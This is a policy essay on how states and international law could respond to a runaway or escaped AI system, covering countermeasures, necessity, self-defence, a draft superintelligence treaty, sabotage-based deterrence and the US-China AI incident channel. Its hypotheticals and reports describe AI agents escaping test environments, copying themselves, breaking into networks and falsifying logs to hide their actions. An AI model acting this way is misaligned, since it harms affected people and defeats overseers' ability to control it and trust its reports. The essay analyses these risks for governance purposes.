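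The damage to trust became clear in October 2011, when Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters. The draft didn't authorise force, but Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from the experience in Libya. A dispute about the most severe response had made even a joint statement impossible. Libya may have been partly a pretext, since Syria was Russia's ally and hosted a Russian naval base. The responsibility to protect survived in a weaker form. The Council still cited it in resolutions on South Sudan, Mali and the Central African Republic, mostly to remind governments of their duties towards their own people.

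Governments could repeat the Libyan mistake if they authorised "all necessary measures" to contain a runaway AI model. Some members might intend only to cut off one cluster of servers. Others might also shut down the developer, then block the home state's supply of advanced chips so that it could not train another such model. International law on force and countermeasures would still limit the response, but members that had meant to approve only the server cutoff would feel cheated. They might refuse to join even a warning about the next incident.

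In November 2011, Brazil proposed a remedy called "responsibility while protecting". States would use force only as a last resort and in proportion to the threat, and the Security Council would monitor how they carried out its mandate. An AI agreement could likewise specify the permitted measure, its target and an end date, and require regular reports to all members. But a precise mandate may not fit the emergency. If the model copied itself to a second country while governments were acting in the first, they would need a new decision in the middle of the crisis. Some governments would prefer a broad mandate for that reason, but after Libya they would probably have trouble getting one.

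### Whether weak pledges help or hinder enforcement

A minimal agreement avoids the Libyan problem by permitting very little, but this invites a different objection. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that weak pledges can take the place of enforcement. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he compares declarations to money, because each one is worth less when governments issue more of them without gaining more power to enforce them. His version of the boy who cried wolf describes a worse situation than Aesop's, since the wolf is real every time and people stop listening because nobody ever does anything about it.

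He distinguishes "iterative" pledges, which lead towards binding rules, from "substitutive" ones, which replace them. Europe's data protection law grew out of decades of non-binding frameworks, so those were iterative. He judges most international declarations on AI to be substitutive. He argues that substitutive pledges do harm because politicians and the public assume that somebody is dealing with the problem, while campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles. People in countries with weak regulators suffer most, since they have few other protections.

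Floridi describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure it. His evidence from the technology industry can support either side. Between 2004 and 2019, companies produced voluntary codes and ethics boards that, in his account, changed little, and the EU then passed binding laws. The codes may have delayed those laws, or their visible failure may have helped make the case for them. Floridi says that evidence of successive declarations making binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong.

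Supporters reply that early agreements prepare for enforcement that governments are not yet willing to accept. Chatham House recommends a set of off-the-shelf tools, including agreements that governments draft before a crisis and adopt when one changes the politics. Negotiators would settle the scope, main obligations and wording in advance. They would leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, the division of costs and limits on sovereignty, until governments decide to bring the agreement into force. The precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which states agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full draft had existed for years before governments were ready to agree.

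The Kigali Amendment is a limited precedent because it added to the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty on the ozone layer that already had nearly universal membership, a fund to help poorer countries comply and restrictions on trade with non-members. A draft AI agreement would have no such treaty to build on. If Downs and colleagues are right, the postponed questions about enforcement determine whether states keep promises that require a lot of them. Chatham House suggests using established enforcement mechanisms, alone or alongside new ones. That would help more with chemical weapons, which already have international inspectors, than with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, which have none.

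Governments can tell before a crisis which kind of pledge they have signed. Floridi offers four signs that a pledge is iterative: it has an expiry or review date, sets a timetable for a binding agreement, gives specific tasks to identifiable parties, and requires some monitoring or reporting. A pledge with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though one with all four can still fail if governments lose interest. Floridi also accepts that narrow agreements on catastrophic risks are more feasible than general frameworks, even between rival powers.

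A minimal agreement could meet all four conditions without any power to punish. Suppose governments promise to notify one another within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model. They name the office in each home state that must send the notice, publish a yearly list of notices and how late each was, and commit to begin talks in three years on a binding treaty that includes joint restrictions. When the talks begin, each government will know which others sent late notices and can consider that before agreeing to rely on them for anything more demanding.

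## Acting without the consent of the state concerned

A state that refuses to stop a dangerous AI system on its territory keeps the ordinary protection of international law. Other states can always respond with retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but legal, such as ending aid, expelling diplomats or refusing to sell it chips. To do something that would normally be illegal, such as freezing the state's assets or disabling a computer on its territory, they need a justification, and some justifications require them to show that the state itself did something wrong.

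The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law.

### When an AI system's act counts as a state's

States are responsible for what their officials do, even when the officials exceed their orders. A ministry whose own AI agent damaged a foreign network would therefore have trouble blaming the software. But most leading developers are private companies, and under Article 8 a private party's conduct counts as the state's only if the party acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this test strictly in the *Nicaragua* case. It found that the United States had heavily supported the contra rebels, but did not treat all their abuses as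 American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, though for a different legal question. Licensing or subsidising an AI company would not meet either test, and ownership alone normally wouldn't.

An agent that acts on nobody's orders is even harder to connect to a state. Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug, and the agent breaks into a foreign server to find the answer. Even if a state had ordered the repair, it would not have ordered the break-in. Article 8 also refers to a "person or group of persons", and no legal system treats an AI agent as a person. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. It adds that states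 are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, which may exclude harm caused by an unpredictable agent.

A state can still become responsible afterwards by adopting the act as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept the hostages. The ICJ held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state. A government that found a runaway model on its territory and kept it running for its own purposes would be in a similar position. Otherwise, the harmed state has to base its case on what the home state failed to do.

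### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The classic case on this duty concerned a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that a state must not allow such injury if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. Later formulations require only "significant" harm, meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover harm through physical consequences. They might cover an AI agent disabling a power station, but would less easily cover one spreading false stories or stealing money.

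Lawyers call this duty of reasonable care due diligence. A state has to try to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its specific treaty duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica because it did not use its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. The court did not require proof that an attempt would have succeeded. By the same reasoning, a home state could not excuse its inaction by arguing that engineers would probably have failed to contain a runaway model.

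A state that denies an incident also controls most of the evidence. The ICJ dealt with this problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. It allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". A country harmed by an AI agent could similarly use network traffic, electricity consumption and its own unanswered warnings as evidence. But Britain had also swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to collect evidence, and the court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

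Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it is. Britain and Israel have expressed doubts, pointing out that states have described it as a voluntary norm. Just Security says only that states "arguably" owe such a duty for AI agents. If the sceptics are right, a home state could ignore a runaway agent without breaking any binding rule, and harmed states would lose the most useful legal response.

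### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would be illegal if it didn't answer another state's illegal act. A harmed state might, for example, suspend a trade agreement until the AI system's home state dealt with it. There is no minimum level of harm, but the response has to be proportionate. In 1978 arbitrators accepted an American plan to suspend some Air France flights after France had blocked a Pan Am service to Paris. In 1997 the ICJ ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately when it diverted most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.

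The harmed state must first demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be meant to secure compliance rather than to punish, so it must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it may target only the responsible state.

The articles do not set a standard of proof, but they hold the acting state responsible for its mistakes. If the home state broke no rule, the countermeasure is illegal, even if the mistake was honest. Several governments, including the British and French, say they do not have to publish the evidence behind an accusation of a cyberattack, so other states may be unable to judge whether a countermeasure was justified.

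If the home state of a runaway AI system took reasonable care, it has done nothing wrong, so nobody, including the harmed state, may take countermeasures against it, even while the system is still doing damage.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity, under Article 25, does not depend on anyone's fault, so it is the best fit for cases where an AI system acts without orders. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state or of the international community, and a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger.

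The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* shows how a state might act without the consent of the state concerned. In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and threatened the coast with a huge oil spill. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but stressed that the danger was extreme and that bombing was a last resort. No government protested, and states later concluded a convention that set out when a coastal state may intervene in such cases. An AI model on servers in another country is a harder case, because the ship Britain bombed was not in another state's territory.

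The evidence available at the time must clearly establish the danger. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable, but a merely possible danger isn't enough, and the acting state is not the sole judge of whether the danger meets this standard. In the Danube case, Hungary said it had abandoned the dam partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ rejected its plea because the danger was uncertain, Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and Hungary had helped cause the situation. The court also said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain. A state that feared superintelligence could rely on this only if it could show that catastrophe was certain, and experts disagree widely about the probability.

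Even experienced arbitrators apply the necessity test inconsistently. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, foreign companies sued over its emergency measures. One tribunal accepted that necessity excused the measures for a time, but another did not.

Most lawyers also think that necessity cannot justify an armed attack, because the ban on aggression is one of the few rules from which states can never depart. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains that necessity does not excuse breaches of the law of armed conflict either, unless a particular rule allows for it, because that law already takes emergencies into account. Necessity could cover a narrow cyber operation to switch off a server. The Netherlands and Germany accept that it can apply to cyber operations, though only in exceptional cases.

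### States that have not been harmed

Articles 48 and 54 cover states that want to help but were not injured by the incident. Under Article 48, any state may demand that a violation stop if the home state owed the obligation to the international community as a whole, or to a group of states that includes the complaining state and shares an interest in the rule. The complaining state may also claim reparation on behalf of the victims. It has to prove the breach and show that the obligation is one of these two kinds, but the violation need not cause any particular amount of harm.

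The ICJ's examples of obligations owed to everyone include the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. In July 2025 the court added the duty to protect the climate system from significant harm. No court has recognized such an obligation for uncontrollable AI, but a group of governments could create one among themselves by agreeing that each member owes all the others a duty to contain runaway systems.

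Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows states that were not themselves injured to take "lawful measures", but leaves open whether these include countermeasures, because the Commission thought state practice was too limited to settle the question. Since then, Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets over the invasion of Ukraine, and many lawyers see this as support for a right to collective countermeasures. Estonia has argued for such a right against cyberattacks, while France has rejected it. The question matters most to small states, which may have no effective countermeasure of their own.

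### Self-defence and the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself by force "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. Many governments think a cyberattack qualifies if it does as much damage as bombs would. An AI agent that crashed passenger aircraft might therefore meet the threshold, but one that stole data would not.

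The ICJ has set a high standard of proof. In 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The court later called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that this was not enough.

Two disputes affect AI in particular. One is whether a state may act before an attack. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The other dispute is whether a state may use force against a private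 group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this argument to justify attacking Islamic State in Syria, but many states and scholars reject it. A runaway model involves no hostile group, so lawyers would have to decide whether an armed attack can occur when no person intended one.

The Security Council can avoid most of these difficulties, because it can act against a threat to the peace without deciding that anyone broke the law or applying a fixed standard of harm or proof. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to the peace, although no state had caused it. But the United States and China, which are home to most leading AI developers, can each veto Council action, and Just Security notes that geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council.

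### Kosovo

If the Council is blocked and no other justification applies, governments may decide to break the law. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. Russia and China opposed the campaign, and NATO acted without the Council's authority. Belgium later pleaded necessity before the ICJ, but the court never ruled on the argument. An independent commission of experts concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate": it broke the Charter, but diplomacy had failed and people needed protection. (The Responsibility to Protect was partly an attempt to prevent another such case.)

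Chesterman points out that Russia later cited these arguments to justify its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia relied at least as much on Kosovo's later declaration of independence as on the bombing, and it would probably have acted without either precedent. But Western governments found it harder to object that force needs the Security Council's approval.

A justified attack on a data centre could set a precedent that other states misuse. Suppose several democracies destroy servers running a model that nobody can control. They publish good evidence, and most governments quietly approve. Five years later, another state bombs a rival's new data centre and claims that the rival's engineers had lost control of a model there, but keeps its evidence secret. The democracies could argue that the cases differ, but there would be no agreed test for distinguishing them.

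### "Protective actions" against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published in November 2025, would supply such a test in advance. It argues that a halt must cover every country to be effective. It estimates that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor might take a couple of years if both countries paused. A ban would therefore have to be enforceable against countries that never signed it.

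Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to start. Any member may then take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and except in emergencies, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The acting state must publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the operation to change a regime or take territory, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured action, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each case afterwards.

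The drafters acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave such threats implicit, but argue that a deterrent works better when everyone understands it and that an explicit rule lets them set limits on its abuse. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The fact that states have carried out such attacks does not establish that the law allows them.

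The legal basis for acting without consent is weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence, but it would allow a strike when a prohibited AI project is imminent, which may be years before any attack. Members could argue that a fellow member had consented in advance by joining. The African Union's founding treaty sets a precedent by giving the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A country that never joined has given no such consent, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

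Another danger is that a state acts by mistake, since a hidden data centre that it suspects of training a prohibited model might be forecasting the weather. To reduce this risk, the draft provides for inspections and a complaints procedure, in which the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. However, an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so either founding member could block one on its own territory. The drafters also recommend AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials as an early measure.

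The treaty's red lines are unusually precise. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a limit some published models have already exceeded. It would also require monitoring of any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. But Article XII requires evidence that the activity is "aimed at" superintelligence, which inspectors cannot establish by counting chips or measuring electricity use.

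The review offers limited protection against pretexts because it takes place after the strike, and if the United States or China carried it out, that country would help judge its own case. An acting state might also sincerely conclude, as in Libya, that the danger will last as long as the government does. The promise not to retaliate would reduce the risk of escalation between members but would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty.

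### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a system of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state is close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. The rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project, and knowing this should deter any state from trying to build such a system.

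Possible responses escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to open attacks on power supplies and strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that the major powers already face these threats, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To keep the situation stable, they advise states to tell one another what steps they might take, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also advise states to build large data centres far from cities and to allow inspections that help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

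These proposals answer some of the objections about escalation and mistakes, but they depend on rivals sharing information during a crisis. If a training run fails for ordinary technical reasons and engineers wrongly blame a foreign attack, their government may retaliate against a country that did nothing. A state could also use the doctrine as a pretext to damage a commercial competitor, and there would be no equivalent of the draft treaty's Executive Council to review its claim.

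The red line is also unclear, whereas a nuclear missile launch is at least a distinct event. Hendrycks and his colleagues worry especially about AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement, because progress could then accelerate suddenly. As with other proposed limits on self-improvement, rivals would have to decide how much automation is too much.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world where states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of war in that world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They think the arrangement could be stable only if states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Security at AI companies would then have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence services. The arrangement could also break down if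 advanced AI no longer required many thousands of chips in one place. Barnett and Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, would prefer to replace mutual threats with an agreement that includes verification.

### An escaped model in a state that denies it

Suppose a model escapes from a developer's test environment and copies itself to rented servers in another country (the host). From there it breaks into hospital networks in two other countries, and several patients die. The host's government says that nothing has happened. None of the four countries has signed an AI treaty.

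| Response step | What is lawful now | What added agreement would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notify | Anyone may warn the host, which has no fixed deadline for replying | A deadline, such as the five days in the draft treaty |
| 2. Share information and help | The others may exchange logs, but may not search the host's premises | Advance consent to inspections at short notice |
| 3. Warn or name | They may issue a joint warning and accuse the host of ignoring the incident | A joint technical team whose findings members accept |
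| 4. Restrict | They may block the servers' traffic and stop chip sales unless a treaty forbids it; if the host has broken its duty, the harmed states may also suspend treaty obligations | A right for every member to restrict a host that refuses inspection, with trade claims waived |
| 5. Act against the host | Harmed states may freeze its assets as a countermeasure if it broke its duty; a remote shutdown needs a countermeasure or necessity argument; force needs self-defence or Security Council authority | Advance consent to the remote shutdown of specified machines, ordered by a named decision-maker |

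The warning at step 1 should include the server addresses and enough of the logs for the host's engineers to check the claim. If the host still does nothing, it cannot claim that it did not know, and the harmed states can argue that it has breached its duty of due diligence, though Britain and other sceptics might question whether that duty is binding. The accusation at step 3 should be limited to this failure, because the evidence does not show that the host attacked anybody. The UN group of experts that drew up the 2015 cyber norms agreed that states should substantiate such accusations.

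The harmed states might justify a remote shutdown as a countermeasure if it only switched the servers off. Wiping them would be harder to defend, because the host could not recover the data. But if the host had secretly been investigating the incident with reasonable care, there would have been no breach and the shutdown would be illegal.

A plea of necessity would not depend on the host's conduct. It would fail if the company that rents out the servers was willing to disconnect them, or if the shutdown also cut off a hospital in the host country. The developer's country may also be unable to plead necessity if it let the developer test the model without adequate safeguards, because it would then have contributed to the danger. The harmed countries have a better case, but they may lack the skills to carry out the operation. They could ask the developer's engineers for help, although it is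 uncertain whether the harmed countries' legal excuse would also cover the developer's country.

Bombing the data centre would be much harder to justify. The harmed states would have to argue that the deaths amounted to an armed attack even though nobody had ordered one, and that the host's inaction entitled them to use force on its territory. Governments dispute both points. The Security Council could authorise the bombing without settling either, unless a permanent member used its veto to protect the host.

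Advance consent would solve more of these problems than any other addition, but only if the host had joined the agreement. A government that expects to be accused has a reason to stay out. The draft treaty's incentive to join is meant to counter this by letting members buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to everyone else. This might persuade a country that wants data centres and cannot make its own chips, but it would do less to attract one that already has a large stock of chips.

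## What states have agreed about AI incidents

The agreements states had reached by December 2026 would be little help to a government facing the escaped model in the last example. None gives advance consent to a shutdown, and most are declarations or press statements. How useful each would be in an emergency depends on which harms its signers named, the highest response step they agreed to take, who accepted it, and whether it binds them.

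### Declarations from Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signers recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to study these risks together and cooperate on policy, but did not commit to telling anyone about incidents.

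At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement naming two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks: helping private groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also planned to work out thresholds above which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign.

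Governments adopted no thresholds at that summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Its closing statement dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and economic development. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The list includes China but not the United States or Britain. The first of the three texts is therefore the only one signed by both leading AI powers, the United States and China.

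There is one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI, but lets them exempt national security and contains no procedure for emergencies.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have authority over most of the leading developers, so a working agreement between them would cover more dangerous systems than a declaration by fifty other countries. Their officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September the US Treasury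 Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House published a fact sheet on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry issued a one-page statement the next day. According to press reports, the two texts agree that both governments will set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned by November.

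The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly in wording, which could matter later. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and described the channel as one for "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Associated Press's summary of the Chinese statement referred to "artificial intelligence-related incidents", and Xi had spoken of AI at the White House two days earlier. American agencies now use "SI" for AI of every kind, so the Americans probably mean the same thing. But a Chinese official could read the term literally and conclude that the channel covers only the most powerful systems, which would exclude a crude agent that disables a port.

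The texts also describe a separate effort on military crises alongside the AI channel. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Nobody has reported a similar memorandum for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The fact sheet and the Chinese statement are each government's own account of a plan, and neither legally obliges either side to answer the other's call.

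### What the channel still lacks

As far as is publicly known, the two governments have not defined "incident", named the agencies that will run the channel or written its operating rules. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In October, experts were still guessing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected several suggestions:

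- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

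These suggestions would treat the same event differently. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If a similar group of agents entered a Chinese company's servers and damaged nothing, Triolo's trigger would require a warning and Chan's would not. Read literally, Triolo's trigger would also require the US to tell China about the Hugging Face break-in, although the agents and the victim were both American. Under Bessent's phrase, incidents that "could threaten national security", a government would decide for itself whether to disclose an incident that embarrasses it.

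A government can share information only about incidents it knows of. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. California's law does not fill this gap, because most of its incident categories apply only after someone has died or been injured. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rule may not cover an AI agent that misbehaves without breaching a network. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was missing.

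The two governments would also have to trust each other with the content of the notices. A useful notice includes details that a rival would like to have, such as what an agent managed to do and which safeguards failed. On 8 September, less than three weeks before the summit's outcome, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. If an American developer found that its weights had been stolen and suspected one of the six companies, American officials who used the channel would be telling the suspect's government what they had noticed and how soon.

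Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, even though a direct line between the two presidents had opened the previous year. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The equipment worked in both cases, but Chinese leaders chose not to talk while they were angry or undecided.

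A closer precedent is a 2015 agreement on cybercrime, in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They also named the American officials who would lead a twice-yearly dialogue and planned a hotline for cases that stalled. These commitments were more specific than anything the two governments have published about AI incidents, but the dialogue still lapsed within a few years as relations worsened.

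The AI channel could still be useful despite these failures. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that it requires no strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He thinks designated contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents would help to establish facts and intentions in the first hours of a crisis. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials will want to know at once whether anyone ordered it. A denial would prove little by itself, but the agent's logs, if sent with an early denial, would be hard to fake in the time available.

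### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced technology for China days before the meeting, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures. It is not publicly clear whether the dialogue planned for November took place.

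The most substantial result of the talks may be an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to this, but VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower, but the White House published it, so others could hold both governments to it. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, from choosing a target to moving supplies, but an officer would not know how much human involvement it requires, since even a soldier who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds has taken part in the decision.

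### What Washington and Beijing refuse

Trump and Xi describe AI in very different terms. In a UN speech on 22 September, Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. He called AI almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

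Their practical positions are closer than this suggests. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was wrong if he meant that Xi wanted no international rules, but closer to the truth about the pace of development. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up with the United States, as a slowdown would if it froze both countries where they are. American developers worry instead that China will get ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in September, but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger.

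"Human control" could therefore mean very different policies. A government could require an off switch and a supervisor for each system and still train new ones as fast as it liked. Or it could halt any project whose engineers cannot show that they would keep control, a kind of limit that both countries have reason to fear from each other. Xi's public statements don't make clear which policy he supports.

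The incident channel suits both governments because it lets their developers continue their work. A joint restriction on a system or a company (step 4) would limit that work, and neither government has offered to accept one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

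### Shared concerns on paper

Documents that the United States and China wrote for their own purposes offer a more hopeful view. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 40 policy documents from American and Chinese governments and companies. They read the documents in the original languages and coded them with categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, to find where the two countries mention the same risks and favour the same approaches to governance.

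Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents in several areas. These include concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for involving many different groups in governance and using AI itself to improve safety. They conclude that the countries have opportunities to cooperate despite their rivalry, and they recommend topics for talks.

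This is good evidence about what the two sides could discuss without a quarrel, but much weaker evidence about what they would do after an incident, because people can express a concern in a document without saying what they would give up to address it. American and Chinese officials may both write that AI systems should be reliable without agreeing to delay a profitable model or to admit to each other that a model has failed.

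Most of these documents also concern the country that wrote them. Governments that all value transparency may require companies to explain their algorithms to domestic regulators, but treat explaining them to a foreign regulator as a security breach and forbid it. Translation can also obscure what a document means. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text that calls for AI *anquan* may be about preventing accidents, protecting the state, or both.

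Company documents are even weaker evidence of governments' concerns, because governments are free to ignore them. Government policy can also change quickly. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, so a count of American concerns based on that order would have been outdated that day.

The September announcement fits this reading. The two governments agreed to talk about risks, as the overlap would suggest, but published no commitment on transparency or reliability. Better evidence of willingness to act would be a step harder than agreeing to talk, such as a contact office with technical staff, a domestic reporting rule written to supply that office with information, or a notice from one government admitting that its own company's agent had done damage.

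### Twenty countries and a proposed institution

Other governments have been more willing to propose new institutions. On 22 September 2026, the day Trump spoke at the UN, twenty countries issued a joint statement there on the most advanced models. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey among the signers. They wrote that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe in general terms, the statement described things that had already happened.

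The signers want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would meet once a model became able to do something dangerous, before it had done so. If tests showed that a new model could break into most hospital networks, for example, states could discuss safeguards before its release. This would be a new kind of trigger, since most existing rules apply only after an incident, and many only after harm.

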